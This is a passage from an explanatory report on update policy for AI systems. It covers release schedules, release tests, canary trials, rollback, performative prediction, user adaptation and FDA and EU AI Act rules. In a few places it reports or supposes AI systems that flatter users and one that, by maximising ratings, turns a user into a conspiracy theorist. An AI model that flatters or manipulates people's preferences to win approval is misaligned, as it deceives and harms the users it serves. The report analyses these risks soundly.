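Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated programs that learned which patients to treat. They used three settings, with 400 training runs in each and 60 candidates per run. Releasing every candidate would have made things worse in 25 to 28 of the 59 updates, on average. In the least noisy setting, with a limit of 0.01 expected harmful updates, the best schedule achieved 82% of the gain from releasing every candidate, compared with 53% for the best regular calendar. The best schedule's first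 update came about a fifth of the way through training, and most of the others came in the first half, when the program was learning fastest. In the noisiest setting, the first update came 39% to 75% of the way through.

Most of the advantage seems to come from choosing when to update. A rival method with the same freedom over dates, but with a fixed risk allowance for every update, was never more than about 6 percentage points behind.

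The researchers also used records from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin or no aspirin. The first of 46 candidates learned from 4,000 records, and each later one learned from 250 more than the one before. Releasing every candidate would have done harm in 22.5 of 45 updates, or half. Even the safest useful update had an estimated 43% chance of making the treatment rule worse, so a cautious operator should have kept the first version.

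These results probably make the schedules look safer than they are, because the researchers chose each schedule and measured its risk on the same training runs. A limit of 0.01 corresponds to only four harmful cases in 400 runs, and a search through so many paths will tend to find some that looked safe by luck. The researchers also describe a safer method that replaces each estimated risk with an upper confidence limit. With this method, at 95% confidence, an update that did no harm in any of the 400 runs still counts as having a risk of about 0.11. A limit of 0.01 would then allow no updates, and allowing even one would take about 4,500 runs, whereas a chatbot's operator has a single history with perhaps a dozen releases.

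### When waiting doesn't help

The calculation assumes that the version in use doesn't affect the data that later candidates learn from. This is reasonable for old trial records but not for a chatbot, whose users react to the version they get. The calculation also counts only average quality, so an update that slightly pleases 98% of users and badly harms 2% can pass as safe. It also treats a disastrous update the same as one that is barely worse than the current version.

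The assumption that candidates improve on average is even more important. If the reward favours flattery, more training may make the system worse, which would make $\mu$ negative. With $\mu/\sigma = -0.1$, an update after 100 periods does harm 84% of the time, and an update after 400 does harm 98% of the time. Waiting protects users from bad luck in training but not from a badly chosen reward, which the operator needs to test for.

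### What a release test has to achieve

A release test can also do harm, by blocking good versions. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, give a condition for when testing and releasing does more good than harm. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are improvements, $G$ their average gain, and $L$ the average loss from the others. If the test passes a share $\alpha$ of the good candidates and $\beta$ of the bad ones, the operator gains on average when

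$$\pi\alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L.$$

Suppose that half of all candidates raise a quality score by 1 point and the other half lower it by 3 (again, invented figures). Releasing everything loses an average of 1 point per candidate. If the operator releases only candidates that pass a test, and the test passes 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, the average becomes a gain of 0.25 points. If candidates must also pass a second test with the same pass rates and unrelated errors, only 1% of bad candidates get through and the gain rises to about 0.31. If both tests are wrong about the same candidates, the second adds nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o update passed several tests, but none measured flattery directly.

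Cheng and colleagues built a strict test for a coding agent that writes short instructions for itself and stores them in memory. The agent tries the same problems with the old and the new instruction, and adopts the new one only if it meets two conditions. The lower end of the 95% confidence range for its improvement on hidden tests must be above zero. On other checks, including problems from earlier rounds, the lower end must show a loss of no more than 2 percentage points. In 27 runs of 12 rounds each, the agent adopted 63 instructions, and the researchers observed no harmful ones. This is encouraging, but the true rate of harmful instructions could still be nearly 5%.

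Passing a test on one kind of task is poor evidence that an update will work on others. In an earlier comparison, an agent scored 0.775 when it never updated its memory. The score fell to 0.713 when the agent used an approved instruction for every kind of task, but rose to 0.816 when it used the instruction only for the kind of task the instruction had been tested on. An operator can therefore make an update safer by limiting where it applies.

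### Regression suites and the cost of labels

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of cases that a new version must still handle correctly, often including failures that the operator has already fixed. For agents that can send emails or run programs, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the steps as well as the result, for example by counting how often the agent breaks a rule along the way.

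Running the suite may take minutes, but people first have to decide which answers are right. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled examples this takes. To measure accuracy to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ that the result is too far off, a standard formula requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

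To keep the error within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, a test needs about 46,000 labels. At two seconds per label, a few engineers can do this in a day. But if an expert needs five minutes to judge a chatbot's answer, 46,000 answers take about 3,800 hours, or nearly five weeks for 20 full-time reviewers. Renggli and colleagues found ways to reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of 100 for common kinds of test. Comparing versions directly can also save work, because questions that both versions answer the same way don't affect the comparison.

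A test suite also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time developers learn whether a version passed, they learn something about the test and can fit the next version to it, even unintentionally. After $H$ results there are $2^H$ possible sequences of passes and failures, and the suite has to be reliable for all of them. For 32 versions, this raises the number of labels required from about 46,000 to 157,000. An operator with a fixed labelling budget therefore has to accept a less reliable test in order to update more often.

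Even a careful test suite misses problems that its tests don't cover. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the release, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line after four days and promised to run a broad suite for every change to that prompt.

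### Which old version to compare with

If operators compare each candidate with the version now in use, as most naturally would, and the test allows small losses, a series of approved updates can add up to a large decline. Drug regulators call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that detects a disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A new version could pass if it improved one measure and lost no more than 5 percentage points on the other.

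In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. Comparing each version only with the last approved one let through about nine updates, and both measures fell from 79% to about 72%. Comparing with the original version prevented most of this decline. But in another simulation, where the software first improved a lot and then alternately got worse and better, comparing with the original let through versions that were much worse than the current one because they still beat the original. Both measures ended at 75%, compared with 80% under stricter rules.

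Feng and colleagues propose a rule that compares each candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses part of this allowance until it leaves the window. The rule prevented the decline in both simulations but delayed good updates. When the software was learning from a growing dataset, its average sensitivity was 82.5% under the rule and 92.2% when every update went through, although it ended at about 95% either way.

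The guarantee also depends on stable conditions, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) emphasises. In a simulation where the better version changed over time, the strict rule approved versions that had looked good on past data, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% if the first version had been kept.

### Trying a version on a few users

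After running the test suite, an operator can release the new version to a small group of users, called a *canary* group. This limits the damage from a bad version, but evidence accumulates slowly with so few users.

Suppose 5% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, and a new version has a fault in 0.8% of conversations, half of which lead to a complaint. (The 0.8% comes from a real case below; the other figures are invented.) The complaint rate rises only to about 5.4%. The operator needs about 60,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the canary group has 5,000 conversations a day, the trial takes 12 days. The trial would need 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A larger group would shorten the trial but expose more people to any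 faults.

Waiting for larger improvements makes these trials smaller, since detecting an improvement twice as large takes only a quarter as many conversations. Running several trials at once saves less time than it seems to, because if two candidates both beat the old version, the operator still doesn't know which is better.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a routing error that, from August 5, 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. On August 29, a routine change to how servers split work raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Its usual checks, including benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups, missed this fault and two others. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they barely affected benchmark scores, and privacy rules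 limited which conversations engineers could read.

Some faults appear only under particular conditions. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn as well, which made Claude seem forgetful. A quick trial in which nobody takes a long break can't reveal this bug. Other faults take time to appear, such as advice that seems helpful today and proves wrong next month. Anthropic has since promised *soak periods* for any change that might make the model less capable, during which the change stays in limited use before its full release. A soak period has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear.

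### What rollback can and can't do

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. It reduces the loss $L$ in the release condition by shortening the time users spend with a bad version, so an operator that can reverse updates quickly can use a less strict test. On January 14, 2026, a deployment reduced Anthropic's capacity and users got error messages. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that the company rolled it back and restored normal service within about four hours. But in 2025, Anthropic took eight days to roll back a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Restoring an old version is usually quick once somebody knows it is necessary.

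Software can automatically roll back a new version when complaints or errors pass a threshold. As with update triggers, a low threshold causes false alarms and a high one misses small declines. A rollback also can't recall an email that an agent has sent or fix code that a user has already copied.

The operator also has to know which update to reverse. The reasoning bug in Claude Code overlapped for 12 days with a change that shortened its default thinking time, and Anthropic added the prompt line six days after fixing the bug. Anthropic says the three changes together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that the complaints were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation. If a fault takes 30 days to find, as the routing error did, one or two updates could have caused it if the operator updates monthly, compared with 144 at Cursor's pace of one every five hours.

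## How do updates change the people who give the feedback?

Rolling back an update restores the old system, but its users may have changed in the meantime. They may have got used to a new style or learned new ways of asking, and their next ratings will partly reflect that. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a borrower will probably default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the result.

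### Retraining on people who have adapted

The tracking model assumed that the best setting moves independently of the system. Now suppose that it depends on the system. A chatbot has a setting $\theta$ for formality, where 0 is neutral, and users of a version with setting $\theta$ ask for $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ on average. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly their wishes respond to what they get. At each update, the operator moves the setting all the way to the average request, so

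$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t.$$

The table starts from a neutral chatbot and uses invented values of $\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Setting after each update | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Settles at about 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings more and more widely |

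With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, people get used to formality, and each update halves the gap between the chatbot's formality and 2. Perdomo and colleagues call a setting like 2 *performatively stable*, because retraining on feedback from the people who use it produces the same setting again. Users of a neutral chatbot would still ask for 1, but the operator would see complaints fade and might conclude that it had found what users wanted. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, each increase in formality makes people ask for an even larger one, so the chatbot never catches up.

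The general condition uses a broader definition of $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that a system with settings $\theta$ will receive. People's reactions have sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for any two settings, where $W_1$ is the smallest average distance by which the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated full retraining settles at a single stable point if

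$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, which gives the limit in the table. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For a neural network, it makes more sense to measure how people react to changes in its predictions than in its weights, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework this way.

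Smaller steps help only when people react against the system. If the operator moves halfway to the average request each time, the settings with $\varepsilon = -1.2$ are 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and the swings disappear. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the setting still grows without limit, but more slowly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining settles faster, and in more cases, when it also uses data from earlier versions. In the example with $\varepsilon = -1.2$, giving equal weight to requests from users of the last two versions would be enough for retraining to settle.

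A stable system isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. To use invented numbers, suppose that some people would answer yes to a question 70% of the time if predictions had no effect on them. The stable model predicts 75%, and its influence raises the true figure to 75%. But the model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83% and raises the true figure to 77%. Its error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) even though it overstates the true figure, because people are easier to predict when they say yes more consistently. An operator who minimised error, including the system's effect on people, would therefore be rewarding the system for making them more predictable.

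*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point end up at the setting with the highest error.

### Releasing after every sample or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for a system that learns from one sample at a time. The operator releases the model after each small adjustment on a per-observation schedule, and only after many adjustments on a batch schedule. Both schedules reach the stable point under the same condition, $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

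In simulations, the per-observation schedule did better when people reacted weakly, and the batch schedule did better when they reacted strongly. One simulation estimated an average that depended on the previous estimate, as in the formality example. Another used real credit records and simulated applicants who changed details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. When applicants could change these details easily, the batch schedule did much better, even though their reactions were far too strong for the proof to apply.

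Between releases, everyone reacts to the same version, so the model can learn how people behave when they use it. If the operator releases an update after every sample, people's behavior changes while the model is still learning from it. If people react only weakly to updates, this hardly matters, and waiting to release only delays progress.

Batches also reduce the number of releases, but they require more data. To bring the expected squared error down to 0.0001, updating after every observation takes on the order of 10,000 samples and as many releases, ignoring constant factors. If batch size grows with the square of the number of releases so far, about 100 releases are enough, but the operator needs on the order of a million samples. This is often worthwhile for a service with many users, because samples are easy to collect and each release makes people adapt again.

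The theory assumes that people adapt immediately and completely, but real users don't. If they take a month to get used to a new style, feedback from the first week mostly reflects their old habits. An operator who updates weekly would then learn from reactions to a mixture of recent versions. This is another reason to wait after an update, but the theory gives no figure for how long.

### When people learn from an AI that learns from them

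Updates can also change what people know. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people who need to find the behaviour that currently works best. At each step, the world has a 1% chance of changing, which makes everyone's knowledge out of date. People can learn alone, which carries a penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time once that penalty is included, or they can copy the AI with no penalty. The AI copies the population, so its chance of being right equals the share of people who were right in the previous step.

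People who are right have a 93% chance of surviving each step, compared with 85% for the others. Each new person inherits a survivor's way of learning, so the ways that work better spread.

After 200,000 steps, about 58% of people were right, with or without the AI. Copying is attractive because it takes no effort, but as more people copy, fewer discover what has changed, and the AI has less new knowledge to pass on. Eventually copying is no better than learning alone. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found the same paradox in 1988 for people who copy each other. Making the AI easier to copy, relative to other people, didn't help. Neither did withdrawing it whenever people would probably do better alone, although they then used it much less often.

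In a simulation by Collins and colleagues, the population did better when people checked the AI's answer and learned on their own if it was wrong. The researchers assumed this behaviour when they varied how often the AI updated. Above a certain frequency, more updates made little difference, so an operator could save money by updating less often. When updates were too rare, collective knowledge suffered, especially if the world changed quickly. But each simulated update copies the population perfectly, with no noisy feedback or faulty releases, so the simulation can't show whether updating too often is harmful.

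Collins and colleagues also suggest updating in response to surprising observations. Snow in Boston in January doesn't require an update, but snow in June might, because it suggests something fundamental has changed. They didn't simulate this trigger. It would probably work better for sudden changes than for gradual ones, since a gradual change may never produce a surprising day. A single surprising report could also be a mistake or a prank, so the operator would need to check it before updating the system.

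In another simulation, each time people copied the AI, their ability to learn alone fell by 10%. After seven uses, it would be less than half its original level. Collective knowledge fell below the level reached when copying did no such damage. When people could also learn from each other, though with a larger penalty, they copied the AI less and knowledge stayed high.

These simulations are too simple to predict what will happen with a real chatbot. They have one AI, one correct behaviour and no disagreement about values, and Collins and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the results. The paradox also depends on the AI learning only from people. When the simulated AI could often discover the right answer for itself using few resources, collective knowledge improved substantially. A coding assistant that runs tests has some of this ability, unlike a chatbot that learns only from ratings.

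### The cost of relearning a better system

People who use an AI regularly learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned that a system's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting those predictions and may make worse decisions than before.

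To test this, the researchers hired people online for a game in which an AI called Marvin helped them identify defective objects. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could also compute the answer, which always gave the right result but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who always accepted its answer would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

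The game lasted 150 rounds. After round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- Marvin's errors stayed within the same group of objects.
- A compatible update changed the pattern of errors without adding new ones, for example by limiting them to *small* blue squares.
- An incompatible update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

Compatible updates improved teams' results. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than with the old, less accurate version of the AI, because players had to learn its new pattern of errors.

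This can happen because of how players are paid. Suppose Marvin is wrong about all blue squares, which are 20% of the objects, and after an incompatible update it is wrong about a different 15%. Before the update, a player who knows the pattern earns \$3.20 per 100 objects. If the player keeps accepting everything except blue squares after the update, 65 of the accepted answers are right and 15 are wrong, so earnings fall to \$0.20. Learning the new pattern raises them to \$3.40. Compared with before the update, the player loses 3 cents per object until they learn the new pattern and gains 0.2 cents per object afterwards. If learning takes 10 objects, making up the loss takes another 150. A player who got another incompatible update after 100 objects would have been better off without the first one.

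This example exaggerates the risk for many uses of AI, because a mistake in the game loses four times as much as a correct answer earns. A user who reads a chatbot's draft before sending it can often correct a new kind of mistake with little effort. The experiment also ended 75 rounds after the update, which is too soon to tell whether the more accurate version would have been worth it in the long run.

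Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Training on more examples made the models more accurate, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can improve the score by adding a penalty to the training loss $L$:

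$$L_c = L + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ is the new model's loss on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible without much loss of accuracy, while a large one could reduce accuracy noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting compatibility to each user, since people rely on a system for different things.

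For a chatbot, compatibility is harder to measure because many questions have no single right answer. Users may also struggle to work out what has changed, as even Anthropic did at first when people complained about Claude Code. Many small updates could keep people relearning constantly, even if each version were slightly better than the last. Releasing related changes together should make relearning easier, and so should announcing small updates, as OpenAI has promised to do.

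### Higher approval from changed people

Users' adaptation can also make an update look better than it is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he gives the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. Over $H$ steps, the total is

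$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

compared with 0 if the system leaves him alone. From three steps onwards, a system trained to maximise Bob's ratings does best by converting him. Asking him at the end to judge the whole experience would make matters worse, since he would then approve of the first step too. Nobody has to manipulate the ratings deliberately for this to happen, and Bob's later ratings are sincere.

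The result depends on how long the operator measures satisfaction. An operator who judged the change by Bob's first reaction would reject it. One who used his average rating over ten steps would see +80. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore make this problem worse. But short-term measures favor clickbait, which gets clicks today and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons. Changing the time horizon alone can't remove every incentive to influence people.

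Regular updates may not correct the problem either. An operator could train the system on people's initial preferences and collect new ones every few months. But if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same, and each update will preserve the change. The result for Bob therefore depends on the starting point, unlike in the formality example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where retraining leads to the same setting wherever it starts.

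### Comparing with people who kept the old version

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparison with how people's preferences would have developed without it. Nobody can observe that development for a single person, but an operator can estimate it for a group by keeping some randomly chosen users on an older version for several months. The operator can then ask these users and the others to judge the same answers, without saying which version produced them. In this invented example, each figure is the share of answers that people approve of.

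| People who judge | Old version's answers | New version's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back group, still on the old version | 70% | 60% |
| Users of the new version | 55% | 80% |

An ordinary comparison of each group's satisfaction with its own version gives 70% and 80%, so the update seems to have improved approval by 10 percentage points. But people who haven't used the new version approve of its answers less than of the old ones. The apparent improvement consists of two parts:

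$$80 - 70 = (60 - 70) + (80 - 60).$$

The new answers scored 10 points lower with people who hadn't adapted to them, and adaptation added 20 points. An A/B test could miss this even if it ran for months, because each group normally rates only the answers it gets. With 1,000 people in each group and one judgement per person, the margin of error for a difference between groups is about 4 points, so a large service would need only a small fraction of its users to detect differences this large.

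The same comparison can estimate $\varepsilon$. If people with a formality setting of 1 ask for 1.5 on average, and people with a setting of 2 ask for 2, each extra unit of formality raises the average request by 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. The operator then has some evidence that repeated retraining will settle, at least if people have had time to adapt and keep reacting the same way.

The comparison has to include people who stopped using the system. If the new version drives away everyone who dislikes it, approval among the remaining users rises even if nobody's preferences have changed. The groups also need to be fairly separate, because users kept on the old version may see the new one at work or read about it. Comparing against an older version measures only the effect of changes made since its release. To measure the whole effect of a chatbot, the operator would need a group of people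 who don't use one, and many of them might use a competitor's.

Comparing users with a held-back group can show that their preferences changed, but not whether the change was good for them. Users may have learned to value more careful answers, or merely become used to flattery. Carroll and colleagues point out that a tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to influence people. They propose a strict test, under which a system's behaviour is acceptable only if a person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have. If the test compared the two releases instead, the update in the table would fail, since the held-back group prefers the old answers. But a tutor whose students resent the exercises until they see the benefit would also fail, and in Bob's case the only behaviour that passes is doing nothing.

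The operator can learn more by returning some users of the new version to the old one. If their judgements move back towards those of users who never left the old version within a few weeks, they had probably only got used to the new style, and a rollback would do little lasting harm. If they still prefer the new answers months later, the update may have taught them something, or changed them in a way they would once have rejected. Asking them why, and showing them what they said before the update, might help the operator tell which.

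## Who decides that an update is merited?

Operators can measure how an update has changed people's preferences, but somebody has to decide whether to keep the update. An *update policy* is a set of rules, written in advance, for who makes that decision and how. Regulators have written such rules for some AI systems, including medical software, and OpenAI has published an account of how it revises its Model Spec.

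### What an update policy should cover

A policy has to answer six questions. The table answers them for an invented case, a chatbot that sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which events count? | Two pharmacists independently confirm that a recommended dose was dangerous |
| What evidence does a change need? | Staff reproduce the fault in the version now in use |
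| Who may decide? | The engineer on duty can restrict the chatbot; a release manager and a pharmacist must both approve a permanent fix |
| How fast? | Four hours for the restriction, two weeks for a decision on the permanent fix |
| What may they change? | The engineer may change only filters and the system prompt; the permanent fix may include new weights |
| How do they record the decision, and who hears appeals? | A dated record gives the evidence, the decision and any objections; someone who took no part in the decision answers appeals within 30 days |

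Two confirmed reports are enough to start the process here, even if nearly every user is satisfied. The engineer can act alone because a filter is easy to remove, while a change that is harder to reverse needs more people to agree. The filter should have an expiry date. Otherwise, although meant to be temporary, it may stay in place for years because nobody has the job of removing it.

The policy should also specify what happens when someone objects. OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. A policy could let any tester delay a release by two days while staff investigate. OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in roughly a year, so delaying every one of them would have added only ten days in total.

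The record should also include decisions not to update. People whose complaints led to no change have the most reason to appeal, but an ordinary list of changes omits their cases. If staff also write down why they rejected a complaint, a reviewer can later notice that they have repeatedly dismissed the same fault.

### Automatic triggers and human judgement

An automatic trigger works at any hour, and pressure from a manager who wants to keep a launch date doesn't affect it. Because the operator sets the condition in advance, outsiders can check afterwards whether the operator followed it. But a trigger responds only to what its designers chose to measure. People can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, or find out that a rise in complaints came from a news story. They are slower, though, and can persuade themselves that a worrying sign means nothing.

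A simple calculation shows when the delay matters more than the better judgement. Suppose that an alarm is real with probability $p$, that a real fault does harm $h$ per hour, and that acting on a false alarm costs $F$. A human review takes $d$ hours and always reaches the right answer. Acting at once costs $(1-p)F$ on average, and waiting for the review costs $phd$, so the operator should act at once if

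$$phd > (1-p)F.$$

With the invented values $p = 0.2$, $h = 100$, $d = 3$ and $F = 50$, the expected loss is 60 from waiting and 40 from acting at once. If a reviewer can answer within an hour, the expected loss from waiting falls to 20, and waiting is better. Waiting is also better if only one alarm in twenty is real, since the expected loss is then 15 from waiting three hours and 47.5 from acting at once.

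The harm $F$ depends mostly on what the trigger does. Returning to a version that worked last week usually does little harm, even if the alarm was false. Retraining a model on misleading feedback, or rewriting a rule about what it should refuse, can do much more damage. Automatic triggers are therefore better suited to stopping or restricting a system than to determining how it should behave afterwards.

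Human reviewers also make mistakes. If nineteen of every twenty alarms are false, reviewers may start to dismiss all of them, so having a person check the alarms from a badly set trigger may achieve little.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

A regulator can also decide on an update before anyone has built it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including AI software. The maker of such software can submit a *Predetermined Change Control Plan* together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain three parts:

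- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also covers labelling and quality control, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

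For example, suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on new scans from the same types of scanner. The methods section would specify how the company selects the scans, which separate scans it uses for testing, and how many strokes a new version must detect. The impact assessment would consider side effects, such as more false alarms. Extending the software to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan.

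The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. If a new version detects 93% of 500 strokes, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably above 90%. With only 100 strokes, the margin is 5 points, and the true rate could be below 90%. A plan that sets only a pass mark would let the company release a version that passed a small test by chance.

The FDA decides on the rules once, and the company then applies them to each version. This can make updates much faster, but only for changes the company foresaw. If an unexpected fault needs a fix that the rules don't cover, the company may have to go back to the FDA, which could delay an urgent update.

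The guidance has changed slowly. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that the FDA issued a draft in April 2023 and a final version 20 months later, in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if only the current customer will use the modified system.

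Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

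Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr thinks the exception can cover learning from user feedback, as long as the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

Suppose that a hiring program shortlists applicants who score above 65, and moves this cut-off in response to recruiters' ratings. The provider could assess every cut-off from 60 to 70 in advance and prevent the program from moving it outside that range. Such limits are harder to set for a model's weights, because nobody can tell from a changed weight how the system will treat applicants. The provider would have to limit the system's behaviour instead, for instance by capping the rate at which it rejects qualified applicants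 from any group. The provider would also have to test for this after each update, which would make it difficult to update the system after every observation.

### Where the EU's line is unclear

Schnurr describes a retailer that bought a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably substantial. Other cases are less clear:

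- The retailer uses the program for all its job openings.
- It retrains the program every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change the results for different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Whether an update needs a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the provider described future changes in the first one. A broad description takes more work at the start and means fewer new assessments later, but it could be so vague that almost any update would fit. Schnurr recommends that regulators publish criteria and lists of examples, with numerical thresholds where possible. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from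 companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in clear rules and probably also in less demanding ones.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of hiring software assess their own systems, while some biometric systems need an independent body. The company that wants to release an update may therefore also decide whether the change is substantial enough to require a new assessment, and then whether the updated system complies. Authorities can intervene later, but by then people may have missed out on jobs because of the update.

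Customers can unexpectedly become responsible for an update. If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, explain known faults and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out its product being turned into a high-risk system.

An approved update can also cause problems in a system that nobody has changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker recalibrates it on newer data, as its change plan allows. Suppose the ward program monitors patients above 10% risk more closely, and the recalibration lowers an elderly patient's estimate from 12% to 9% (these figures are invented).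 The new estimate may be more accurate, but the patient now gets less sensitive monitoring. The ward program's maker had tested it with the old estimates. Neither maker has made a substantial modification, so the hospital would be wise to test the two programs together again after either one changes.

### Feedback loops, live tests and dates

Article 15(4) of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring program underrates career changers, the company hires few of them. The next training set then contains few career changers who did well in the job, and the new version may rank them even lower. Retraining more often would only speed this up.

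To find such a bias against an ethnic group, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A 2026 EU amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, won't work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

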